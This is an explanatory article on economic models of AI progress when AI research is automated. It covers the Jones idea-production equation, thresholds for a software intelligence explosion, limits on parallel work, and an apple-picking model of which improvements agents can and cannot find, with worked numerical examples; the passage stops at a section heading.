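# Modelling AI progress when automated research runs into diminishing returns

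## What these models try to predict, and the terms they use

Economic models of AI progress estimate how fast AI systems will improve, given what their developers spend on research. Their equations come from growth economics, where researchers have used them to study crop yields and computer chips. In the original versions, people do all the research. AI companies (called labs in this field) now also use *agents*, which are AI systems that propose, code and test improvements without human help while they run. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent to work for about two days on the program that trains a small language model. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that the agent tried about 700 changes, kept about 20, and cut the time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by roughly 11 per cent.

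If an agent improves an algorithm more cheaply than a person for the first $1,000, why not run it twice and get twice the gain? METR (2026), a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, asks almost exactly this in a July note on agents' optimisation ability. Suppose $1,000 of agent time makes a training program 1 per cent faster, where a person would need $2,500. If every further $1,000 bought another 1 per cent, a million dollars, which is very little for a large lab, would make the program about 21,000 times faster. By comparison, the whole field took seven years, from 2019 to 2026, to make training to GPT-2's level about 700 times faster.

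Cunningham and Shetty, both of METR, estimate that as of March 2026 an agent could add about a week of professional work to an already well-tuned algorithm (later in the same article they say about a month). They add that "you can't get two weeks labor by running an agent twice," so the second run must be worth less than the first. They say this is because an agent can find only some of the possible improvements.

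### What AI research produces

A lab can build a more capable model in two ways. It can use more *training compute*, the total amount of calculation used to train the model, or its researchers can find methods that get more out of the same calculation. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, published Anson Ho's article *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026. In it, Ho describes the second way as reducing the compute a lab needs for the same capability, through better algorithms or data. The standard example is the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network for text, to the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. A more modest example is filtering bad text out of the training data.

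*Algorithmic efficiency* is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when the compute needed halves. *Effective compute* is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute. In an example from METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a new model uses twice the compute of an old one and its algorithms need only half as much compute for the same performance, so effective compute is four times as high.

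Models become more capable as effective compute increases. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The paper estimates that each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points. If better algorithms work just like extra compute, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025.

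Estimates of the speed of efficiency gains vary a lot. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a set performance halved about every eight months, which is close to a threefold gain each year. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time is roughly 5 to 14 months. The 700-fold gain on GPT-2 training works out at a similar pace, with a halving every nine months. Ho's best guess for all of training, including the later stages that teach a model to reason, is far higher, at about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of twofold to fiftyfold. He warns that he might give a different number on another day.

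The multiplication also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found otherwise in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the size of the training run, from 6.3-fold at 10^15 calculations to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16, according to Epoch AI. Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme formula to show why this matters. In it, capability equals training compute, T, times the smaller of T and efficiency, A. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A again to 200 adds nothing until the lab gets more compute. Real training is surely not that extreme, and the experiments were small, stopping about five orders of magnitude short of the scale to which Gundlach and colleagues extend their estimates.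 Still, if they are right, a lab with a fixed stock of chips would get less from better algorithms than the simple product suggests.

### What the next dollar buys

The *marginal return* is the extra progress from the next dollar or hour of research. The $2,500 in the puzzle is an estimate from METR, which interviewed contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR concluded that another 1 per cent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 of a skilled person's time, which is a marginal return of about 0.4 per cent per $1,000.

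The marginal return is easy to confuse with the average return. Suppose the first $1,000 spent on an agent brings a 1 per cent improvement and the second brings 0.2 per cent. The agent's average return is 0.6 per cent per $1,000 and its marginal return is 0.2 per cent, with the person's return somewhere between the two. A lab that looks at the average will keep paying for the agent when it should have gone back to the person.

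Economists often describe returns with an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. If the elasticity of progress to research effort is a constant 0.5, a lab has to quadruple its effort to double its progress. *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) uses elasticity to relate a lab's spending on agents, E, to the value it gets from them, V. The elasticity is the marginal return, dV/dE, multiplied by E/V. A sensible lab stops spending when one more dollar brings back one dollar of value. The marginal return is then 1, so the elasticity is just E/V. This has the slightly surprising implication that a lower elasticity means more value from the same spending. Spending $1,000 yields $2,000 of value if the elasticity is 0.5, and $10,000 if it is 0.1.

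The faster an agent's returns fall off, the more value the lab has gained per dollar by the time it stops paying. Cunningham concludes that agents' share of a lab's budget is a poor guide to what they contribute. The argument assumes that the lab judged its spending well and that the contributions of agents and people simply add up. The second assumption fails if both are looking for the same improvements.

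Agents also need *experimental compute*, which is computing power used to test research ideas, as distinct from training the final model or running the agents. Cheaper agents do not by themselves make this testing cheaper. In METR's own agent runs on NanoGPT, experiments made up around 70 to 90 per cent of most bills, and the agent's thinking made up the rest. METR thinks its set-up was wasteful, but experiments take up most of the research compute inside labs too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs.

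A *greedy* (or myopic) lab spends each next dollar where it gives the largest immediate gain and ignores the effect on later returns. If $1,000 would buy a 1 per cent gain from an agent or a 0.4 per cent gain from a person, a greedy lab picks the agent, even if the person's idea would have let agents find another 2 per cent next month. A forward-looking lab would count that later gain. Human ideas may well help agents in this way in practice. Cunningham and Shetty say that human discoveries make room for agent discoveries, but that their model assumes they do not.

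### Level, rate and acceleration

The claim that AI is speeding up AI research could mean that efficiency has jumped to a higher level, that it is growing at a faster rate, or that its growth rate keeps rising. These lead to very different futures. Suppose that without agents, efficiency doubles every year, going from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16 over four years. With agents, it reaches 4 instead of 2 by the end of the first year. The table shows three ways efficiency could grow from there.

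| Growth path | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump in level, then doubling each year as before | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| A faster rate that stays constant (fourfold each year) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| A rate that keeps rising (fourfold, then 8, 16 and 32) | 1 | 4 | 32 | 512 | 16,384 |

After one year, the paths are indistinguishable. After four years, efficiency on the path with a single jump is twice what it would have been without agents, and it will stay at that multiple. On the path with a rising rate, the multiple is about a thousand.

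Cunningham and colleagues use the term *self-sustaining acceleration* for progress that keeps speeding up while human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. In practice, those inputs have been growing quickly. Staff at the leading labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Some of any speed-up may therefore be due to increased spending on staff and chips.

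Full automation does not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration either. Cunningham and colleagues argue that progress can slow down even when machines do all the research, if each new idea is enough harder to find than the last. They disagree with the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. They also use "intelligence explosion" to mean capabilities that would go to infinity in finite time, which is a stronger claim than acceleration.

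The popular phrase "recursive self-improvement" hides these differences. In a note on the same paper, METR points out that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, others only for growth faster than exponential, and others only for AI that improves itself without human involvement.

Real data are also hard to sort into the rows of the table. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability. On three measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. The reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep. Epoch AI calls this acceleration, but in the table's terms it is a jump followed by a faster constant rate. Several curves that keep getting steeper also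 fitted each of those three measures well, so it is unclear from the data whether the rate is still rising. A single straight line fitted best on the fourth measure, a test that gives models only five attempts at working code and no outside tools.

### AI's part in research, and who needs the forecasts

Modellers have described AI's part in research in three ways:

- AI speeds up people: it takes over some of a researcher's tasks, so that each researcher gets more done.
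- AI replaces people: one system can do everything a human researcher does, and a lab can have as many of these systems as it has compute to run.
- AI does only the part within its reach: agents find the improvements they are able to find, and people have to do the rest until a more capable generation comes along.

Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model takes the last approach, treating improvements as apples and the agent as a robot that can only pick the low ones. Most models in which AI speeds up or replaces people describe the state of research with a single number. Cunningham and Shetty read both kinds as predicting that more capable AI permanently speeds up progress. Their own model predicts a jump with each generation of agents, then a return to the old rate. They don't expect distinct steps in the overall record, because labs release new models so often that the jumps would blur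 together, and because people also use AI as an assistant. This makes the model hard to refute with a smooth curve alone.

Labs need these forecasts to decide how to divide their budgets between agents and people. Risk assessors need them too. METR says its priority is to assess the risks of frontier AI, and that the capability of future systems is one input to that assessment. Governments worry mostly about speed. Cunningham and colleagues argue that rapid progress would leave less time to put safeguards in place, that laws and regulators could fall behind, and that a slight lead in skill could give a country or company far more power than its rivals.

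Informed people disagree about how likely this is. In August 2025 METR published a pilot survey of eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. METR asked them how likely it was that, before 2029, some two-year period would bring as much growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The specialists' median answer was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent. When METR told them to assume that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians moved closer, to 20.5 and 18 per cent. With eighteen participants, these numbers are rough. The question also covers only the rate of growth, so a two-year burst that then died away would count, as would the start of a self-sustaining acceleration.

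This difference matters to an official writing rules for the following years. If efficiency reaches 4 after one year, as in the table, an official who believes that AI has permanently sped up research will plan for 256 by the fourth year, while one who believes that agents have already made the improvements within their reach will plan for 32, or somewhat more if new agents arrive in the meantime.

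## Models that describe progress with a single number

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for technological progress in which new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Several recent forecasts of automated AI research start from it. They put algorithmic efficiency, A, in the place of technology:

growth rate of A = δ × R^p × A^(−β)

Here R is the research input at a given moment, such as the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive they are. The exponents p and β describe two kinds of diminishing returns. (Many papers write λ for p. They also tend to give the absolute gain in A instead of its growth rate, which turns the last exponent into 1 − β.)

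### Why returns fall

The exponent p allows for duplicated effort, which economists call "stepping on toes". Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if p is 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if p is 0.5. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* uses a p of about 0.7 for a lab growing from 800 staff to 4,000, and 0.3 for one growing from 4,000 to 200,000. With these values, the first fivefold increase in staff multiplies the rate of progress by 3.1, and the further fiftyfold increase multiplies it by only another 3.2. Both values are guesses, and the second is deliberately low.

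The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose β is 1 and a team of fixed size doubles efficiency in a year. The next doubling will take the same team two years, and the one after that four. If β is 0.5, those two doublings will take about 1.4 years and two years.

So a fixed number of researchers can't keep efficiency growing at a steady rate. Cunningham and colleagues note that this matches the record in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth has needed more and more research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) summarises Jones's explanation that technology kept growing anyway because better technology let the population grow, and the larger population advanced technology further. Automated research could run a similar feedback loop much faster, because copying an agent takes far less time than raising a scientist.

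### From current effort to cumulative effort

A rearranged version of the equation is often easier to use. Take p as 1. The growth rate of A is (dA/dt)/A, so

A^(β−1) dA = δ R dt

Now add up both sides from the beginning of the field, when A was close to zero, until today. The left side comes to A^β/β. The right side comes to δX, where X is all the research done so far. Therefore

A = (βδX)^(1/β)

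Efficiency (A) grows as cumulative research (X) to the power 1/β. Each doubling of X therefore produces 1/β doublings of A, and this number is the *return to research*, r. For a field with 10,000 researcher-years behind it, if r is 1, doubling efficiency takes another 10,000 researcher-years, and the next doubling takes 20,000 more. If r is 2, the same field doubles its efficiency twice with another 10,000. If r is 0.5, it needs another 30,000 to double its efficiency once.

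When some research effort is duplicated, r equals p/β, as long as research input grows by a steady percentage each year. Efficiency then grows r times as fast as research input.

### AI that speeds up people

Suppose AI does a share f of all research tasks, so fast that they take no human time. People can then spend all their time on the remaining tasks and do 1/(1 − f) times as much work. That is twice as much if AI does half the tasks, ten times at 90 per cent and a hundred times at 99 per cent. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues trace the economic literature on the subject to Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), who worked out when such automation could make economic growth accelerate.

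In the Jones equation, a single improvement of this kind speeds up progress only temporarily. Suppose AI doubles every researcher's output and then gets no more useful. If p is 1, efficiency grows twice as fast at first. But the lab also reaches the harder ideas sooner, so growth gradually returns to r times the growth of the human workforce, the rate it was heading towards before. Efficiency ends up 2^r times as high as it would have been. Cunningham and Shetty's reading that models of this kind predict a permanent speed-up therefore holds only if ideas don't get harder to find (β is zero) or if the multiplier keeps rising.

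Let ε be the percentage increase in the multiplier when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. If the number of human researchers stays the same, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(pε − β), so progress speeds up by itself when pε is greater than β, or equivalently when ε × r is greater than 1. This means each 1 per cent increase in efficiency has to raise researchers' productivity by more than about 1.43 per cent if r is 0.7, or 0.83 per cent if r is 1.2.

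Cunningham and colleagues generalise this condition. They model efficiency as raising AI capabilities, which in turn help produce new improvements. They multiply the elasticities of these two steps and add the direct effect of efficiency on further improvements, which is 1 − β in the Jones equation. Progress accelerates if the total exceeds 1. They stress that the elasticities may change, so acceleration could begin and later stop, for instance when a lab runs short of people, chips or data.

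A forecast with actual dates comes from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a note that Thomas Kwa wrote in February 2026. Kwa wanted a simpler alternative to the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. His has eight:

growth rate of A = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × A^(−β)

L is human labour and C is compute, and α and ζ are the exponents that set how much each contributes. The automated share f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, but never quite reaches 100 per cent. Kwa assumes that f was between 25 and 50 per cent in January 2026, when efficiency was growing fivefold a year. He also assumes that research staff double and compute grows 2.6-fold every year until 2029, and that both grow more slowly after that.

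In the median simulation, AI research passes 99 per cent automation in late 2032 (the same note elsewhere gives mid-2032). Most runs reach between 300 and 3,000 times the research output by 2035. Kwa built the model in about 15 hours and describes its parameter values as educated guesses. He doubts that anyone can check it against data from before 2026, since AI did so little of the research then. The date of 99 per cent automation depends most on β and on how quickly automation rises with capability, while the other parameters have modest effects. Setting β at 0.9, near the top of his range, delays it to about 2034.

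Even so, the model never produces self-sustaining acceleration. On Kwa's curve, a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises the multiplier 1/(1 − f) by v × f per cent, where v measures how readily extra capability turns into automation. With constant staff and compute, growth would speed up only if α × v × f were greater than β. In Kwa's ranges, α is at most 0.35 and v at most 0.67, so α × v × f stays below 0.24, while β is at least 0.3. Almost complete automation makes research far faster in this model, but only because labs keep adding staff and compute.

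### AI that supplies the researchers

The condition changes if AI can do every research task. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, examines this case with a fixed stock of computer hardware. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

In the paper's toy model, one automated researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency has doubled, so the same hardware can run two researchers. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last (six, then 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each needs only 1.5 times as many, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and so on, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only if the number of papers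 needed more than doubles each time the workforce doubles.

The same result follows from the Jones equation. The number of automated researchers is proportional to compute multiplied by efficiency, so R can be replaced with C × A:

growth rate of A = δ × C^p × A^(p − β)

With C constant, growth speeds up if p is greater than β, that is, if r is greater than 1. This is the earlier condition with ε equal to 1, since 1 per cent more efficiency now provides 1 per cent more researchers. (Ord uses r for a different quantity, 1 + p − β, which also exceeds 1 exactly when p is greater than β.) The substitution assumes that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to run a model as much as the compute needed to train it.

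If p is 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes one month.

| Return to research | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 10th | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.7 | 30 days | 41 days | 55 days | 74 days | 100 days | 440 days | 4.5 years |
| r = 1 | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 10 months |
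| r = 1.2 | 30 days | 27 days | 24 days | 21 days | 19 days | 11 days | 6 months |

With r at 1.2, the equation gives infinitely many doublings in about 279 days. A lab could still make very fast progress in its first year with r well below the threshold. At 0.7, progress is already slowing down, but efficiency rises 32-fold in the first 300 days. Forethought compares this increase with the current yearly improvement of the best AI systems from all sources, including better and more hardware.

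The first doubling matters a lot for the same reason. Forethought expects that labs could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers soon after full automation, and guesses that the doubling time would fall from about six months to one or two months. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* uses a thought experiment to argue that a large speed-up is plausible. It describes a company that has 800 ordinary researchers, one week, and as much compute as a normal lab with 4,000 researchers uses in a year. The company would surely achieve much less than the normal lab. By the same reasoning, 200,000 automated researchers with that same total compute, each as good as the best humans and 50 times as fast, should achieve much more than the normal lab. The paper's best guess is a 20-fold speed-up.

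The argument assumes the two comparisons are alike, and they may not be. A reader objected in the comments that progress could be limited by how many experiments a lab can run at close to full scale, which a million extra researchers wouldn't change. The objection also applies to estimates of r from past data, because labs were adding chips throughout the period. Forethought answers that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and that labs can learn from small experiments, as when OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Still, Forethought lowers its best guess for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2 when hardware is constant, so progress could either fade or accelerate.

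Training time also limits how fast the loop can run. If each generation of AI has to train for months before it can help with the next, each trip round the loop will take at least that long. Forethought replies that labs could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for example, could let a lab train a model ten times as large in a third of the time. Ord is less sure that this removes the problem. He shows that efficiency can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time for one trip round the loop shrinks towards zero, however much each generation improves on the last. He adds that growth can accelerate forever without reaching infinity in a finite time, for example when the absolute gain in A is proportional to A × log A. So a limit on training time could rule out the last part of the r = 1.2 path and still leave a long period of acceleration before it.

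Researchers can use the model without believing in the infinity. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes in it, and he expects some limit missing from the equation to take effect first. Davidson and Houlden (2025) include such a limit in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Their results depend on the initial speed-up from automation, the later returns to research, and how far AI starts from the physical limit on efficiency. They give a 60 per cent probability of a software intelligence explosion compressing more than three years of progress at the current pace into one year.

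### When several kinds of research feed each other

Software research also draws on progress in other fields, most obviously computer chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the Jones model to a network of research sectors in which progress or automation in one can make research in the others more productive. They also add an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

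A stripped-down example with two sectors shows why a little automation outside software can matter. Suppose that the automated workforce is proportional to algorithmic efficiency multiplied by chip performance. AI does all the software research, where the return is 0.8. In chip research the return is 5, which is Forethought's rough historical figure for AI chips, but AI contributes little there: 1 per cent more automated researchers adds only 0.05 per cent to the research input. If the automated workforce grows by 1 per cent, software then improves by 0.8 per cent and chips by 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent. Together they expand the workforce by 1.05 per cent, slightly more than the increase that started the process. Progress accelerates, although neither sector could have managed it alone. (The example lets better chips replace old ones at once, when in reality a lab has to wait for factories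 to make them.)

Davidson and colleagues calibrated their simulation to trends in AI progress. In it, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in the other sectors lead within six years to a singularity, the point where the equations give infinite growth. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. That is a big condition, and the simulation also assumes that software research is fully automated. It is much better evidence of how strongly the loops could reinforce each other than of when anything will happen.

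Separate labs can reinforce each other in a similar way. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback from AI to AI research with how fast further progress gets harder. In its version with several organisations, the field can pass the threshold even when no single lab does, because labs benefit from each other's improvements. An r measured inside one company could therefore understate the feedback in the whole field.

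### Limits on parallel work

All of these models let a lab advance as fast as it likes by adding enough researchers at once. When p is less than 1, the lab needs more researchers to reach a given speed, but there is still no limit on speed. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) finds this implausible and gives the example of a factory that builds robots. However many engineers the factory hires today, it won't be twice as productive ten minutes from now. The engineers have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over, and some of these steps have to wait for others.

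He therefore adds a quantity called *parallelisation technology*, which covers the tools that let researchers divide up work, do it in parallel and combine the results, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. This technology limits how much research effort a lab can use at once. If the limit rises at least as fast as the supply of automated researchers, the usual results hold. If it rises more slowly, an explosion may still happen but take longer, or automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

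In terms of the Jones equation, suppose the limit rises by q per cent for every 1 per cent rise in efficiency. Once the limit holds research back, progress accelerates only if q × r exceeds 1. With r at 1.2, progress still accelerates if q is 0.9, but it fades if q is 0.7. An estimate of r is then not enough to forecast an explosion, but it can still rule one out, because with r below 1 even an unlimited ability to work in parallel wouldn't produce one. Duplicated effort can have a similar effect. If p fell from 0.7 to 0.3 as the workforce grew, as in the guesses from *Slow corporations*, r would fall by more than half.

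Some parts of AI research have to happen in sequence. Each step of a training run needs the result of the previous step, so more chips allow more runs but don't make any one run instantaneous. A million automated researchers would also need a million useful things to do, and copies of one model tend to have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But automated researchers can share code and results without years of training, so he thinks the switch from people to machines could bring a large one-off improvement in coordination.

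Nobody knows how fast the limit would rise after that. Trammell proposes giving the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, to larger and larger groups of agents for a fixed time, to find the group size at which extra agents stop helping. For now, his argument adds serious uncertainty to the forecasts but does not show that they are wrong.

### What a single number leaves out

A model that measures research ability only by efficiency treats having better researchers as equivalent to having more of them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models. Its own model uses two quantities: the share of research tasks that AI can do, and how much AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks.

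Efficiency also doesn't show how a lab made its progress. Two labs might start with identical training programs. At one, an agent cuts the program's compute needs by 11 per cent by adjusting hundreds of settings, while a researcher at the other achieves the same saving by inventing a new network design. The agent's improvement is shallow and the researcher's is deep, but A is now the same at both labs. If they spend the same amount on research next month, the Jones equation gives them the same rate of progress.

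The next $1,000 of agent time will probably buy more progress at the second lab, though. The agent has already used up many of the easy adjustments at the first lab. Most of them are still available at the second, and the new design may have added settings that nobody has tuned yet. Better estimates of p and β wouldn't reveal this difference, because the equation has to use the same values for both labs.

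## Separating the improvements agents can find from those they cannot

The apple-picking model does distinguish between these two labs, because it describes the state of research with two numbers. One is the share of possible improvements that are undiscovered and that an agent could find, and the other is the share that are undiscovered and that only people could find. In the metaphor, these are the apples still on the low and high branches of a tree. A person can reach them all but picks the low ones more slowly than the robot does.

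Cunningham and Shetty take examples of both kinds of improvement from the NanoGPT speedrun. One AI-contributed change replaced slow loops with faster library calls and saved about 1.2 per cent of the training time. Another merged two operations on the chip and saved about 0.9 per cent. By contrast, Muon, a new rule for updating a network's weights during training, came from original mathematical work by people in October 2024 and cut training time by 21 per cent. Developers have since used it in models with up to a trillion parameters.

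An improvement counts as low-hanging if an agent can find it. This definition is slightly circular, because nobody can know what an agent can find on a problem before running it. The authors expect the share of improvements within agents' reach to vary between problems. In pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, it is expensive to check whether a change will work at full scale, so they think most of the remaining improvements are out of reach. They expect more to be within reach in elicitation, which means getting better results from a finished model through prompts and tools, because an agent can test ideas cheaply. They call their diagrams of these differences "very heuristic".

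### The equation

The share of improvements that nobody has found yet is

remaining = λ × exp(−rH·xH − rA·xA) + (1 − λ) × exp(−rH·xH)

- λ is agent reach, the share of all possible improvements that the agent is able to find.
- xH and xA are the total amounts spent so far on people and on agents.
- rH and rA are the rates at which people and agents find undiscovered improvements within their reach, per unit of spending.
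- exp(−z) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power −z.

The first term covers the improvements that both people and agents can find. The second covers those that only people can find, so agent spending has no effect on it. The exponentials come from assuming that each small amount of spending yields a fixed proportion of the remaining improvements. If rH is 0.1, a unit of spending on people yields about 9.5 per cent of them.

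This example uses λ = 0.3, rH = 0.1 and rA = 1, which are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates. A lab that spends 1.35 units on an agent and nothing on people reduces the low part from 0.3 to 0.3 × exp(−1.35) = 0.078. The high part stays at 0.7, so 0.778 remains. A second identical run cuts the low part to 0.020, and 0.720 remains. The first run found 22 per cent of all possible improvements and the second found less than 6 per cent. In the model, this is why a lab can't just run the agent twice.

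| Spending | Remaining, agent only | Remaining, people only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.905 |
| 1.35 | 0.778 | 0.874 |
| 2.7 | 0.720 | 0.763 |
| 3.43 | 0.710 | 0.710 |
| 5 | 0.702 | 0.607 |
| 10 | 0.700 | 0.368 |

### Why agents lead and then fall behind

At the start, the agent finds improvements at a rate of λ × rA = 0.3 per unit and people find them at rH = 0.1, so the agent is three times as productive. It starts ahead only if λ × rA is greater than rH. An agent with an rA of 0.2 would be twice as fast as a person on the improvements within its reach, but it would be slower overall from the start, because 0.3 × 0.2 is 0.06, which is less than 0.1.

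The two curves cross at about 3.4 units, the budget at which an agent and a human who started from the same place have made equal progress. METR calls this budget the *expenditure horizon*. At larger budgets, people make more progress than the agent, which levels off at 0.7. Cunningham and Shetty see roughly this pattern on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that both human experts and agents have attempted. In a July survey of ways to measure agents' ability, METR (2026) says this pattern holds for most tasks today but warns that it could change. If an agent did better than people at every budget, the curves would never cross.

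A faster agent hardly moves the crossing point. If rA doubles to 2, the curves cross at 3.6 instead of 3.4, because by then the original agent had already found nearly everything within its reach. Raising λ from 0.3 to 0.4 moves the crossing to 5.1. It therefore matters whether rA or λ improves between generations of models. METR's survey cites two papers on this. McFadyen and colleagues (2026) attributed the gains in their tests mainly to greater reach and reliability, while Folkerts and colleagues (2026), who tested agents on simulated cyber attacks, thought that newer models were both more efficient and more capable.

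Real agent curves may flatten more gently than the equation implies. METR found that newer agents working on NanoGPT gained roughly the same amount from each doubling of their budget, into the thousands of dollars. In the worked example, agents find another 7.2 per cent of improvements when the budget doubles from 0.5 to 1, and another 7.0 per cent when it doubles again. The next two doublings add only 3.5 and 0.5 per cent. So the model can match METR's pattern only over a limited range of budgets. A likely reason is that some improvements within an agent's reach are harder to find than others, whereas the single rate rA treats them all as equally easy.

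### How earlier work affects an agent's results

The equation can also be written as

remaining = exp(−rH·xH) × [λ × exp(−rA·xA) + 1 − λ]

Earlier human work multiplies the whole agent curve by the same factor. Suppose people have already spent 5 units, which leaves 0.607. An agent run of 1.35 units reduces this to 0.472, and unlimited spending on agents would reduce it to 0.7 × 0.607 = 0.425. The agent finds fewer improvements than it would have from scratch (13 per cent of the original total instead of 22), but it still removes 22 per cent of what was left. It also beats the best human result, which it could never do from scratch because it couldn't get below 0.7.

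The crossing point doesn't change, because the human curve from this starting point is multiplied by the same 0.607. Earlier agent work, by contrast, removes only the low-hanging improvements, so it lowers the share of the remaining improvements that another agent of the same type can find.

| Earlier spending on agents | Share of the remainder within reach | Crossing point for the next agent |
|---|---|---|
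| 0 | 30% | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 21% | 1.9 |
| 1 | 14% | 0.7 |
| 1.35 | 10% | 0 |

After 1.35 units, the agent and a person are equally productive on the next dollar, and the agent falls behind immediately afterwards. A greedy lab would also stop paying for the agent at this point. The agent is no worse than before, but its expenditure horizon would be zero in a test that started here.

This makes it hard to choose a fair starting point for a test. METR began its main NanoGPT runs from the March 2026 record, which already contained some AI-generated improvements, so it expected smaller gains. It had also tried starting from a November 2024 version, but in those runs it found signs that the agents knew about later human improvements from their training data, which would make them look better than they are.

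Credit is hard to divide for a similar reason. With 5 units spent on people and 1.35 on an agent, the two together find 52.8 per cent of all improvements. People alone would have found 39.3 per cent and the agent alone 22.2 per cent, which adds up to 61.6 per cent, allowing for rounding. The sum is higher because it counts twice the improvements that both would have found on their own. The contributions therefore can't simply be added, although the earlier argument about agents' share of a lab's budget assumed they could.

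When people resume work after an agent run, they still find 9.5 per cent of the remaining improvements with each unit of work. In the terms of the first section, the agent run is a jump in level, because it has reduced the remaining improvements by 22 per cent without changing the rate at which people reduce them further.

### Fitting the model into the Jones equation

The remaining share falls towards zero, whereas algorithmic efficiency (A) can keep growing. To connect the two, Cunningham and Shetty set

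A = [ln(1/remaining)]^(1/β)

where ln is the natural logarithm and β is the Jones exponent for how quickly ideas get harder to find. If people do all the work, ln(1/remaining) is just rH·xH, so

A = (rH·xH)^(1/β)

Apart from a constant, this is the cumulative form of the previous section's Jones equation with p equal to 1. The elasticity of efficiency with respect to human effort is 1/β, no matter how much work people have already done.

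With agents included, the logarithm splits into a human part and an agent part:

ln(1/remaining) = rH·xH + ln(1/[λ × exp(−rA·xA) + 1 − λ])

The agent part can never exceed ln(1/(1 − λ)), which is 0.357 in the example. People would need 3.57 units of spending to add as much, so the agent can never be worth more than 3.57 units. Its first run costs 1.35 units and does the work of 2.51 units of human spending. The second costs the same but does the work of only 0.77 units, so paying people would have been cheaper.

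The agent's elasticity falls as a result. If β is 1 and the agent starts from scratch, its elasticity is close to 1 at first, then falls to 0.54 after 1.35 units, 0.23 after 2.7 and 0.04 after 5. People's elasticity stays at 1. A forecaster who measured an agent's returns over a small budget and assumed a constant elasticity would greatly overestimate the returns from a large budget.

The conversion also means that the same agent raises efficiency less in a mature field. With β at 1, a run of 1.35 units raises efficiency by 50 per cent if people have already spent 5 units, but by only 2.5 per cent if they have spent 100. In both cases the agent removes 22 per cent of the remaining improvements and replaces 2.51 units of human work. The conversion was chosen to make human effort match the Jones equation, and was not derived from how improvements to real algorithms combine. A different conversion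 could change the gains a lot, but it would not move the crossing point, because it would apply equally to people and agents.

### Relaxing the assumptions

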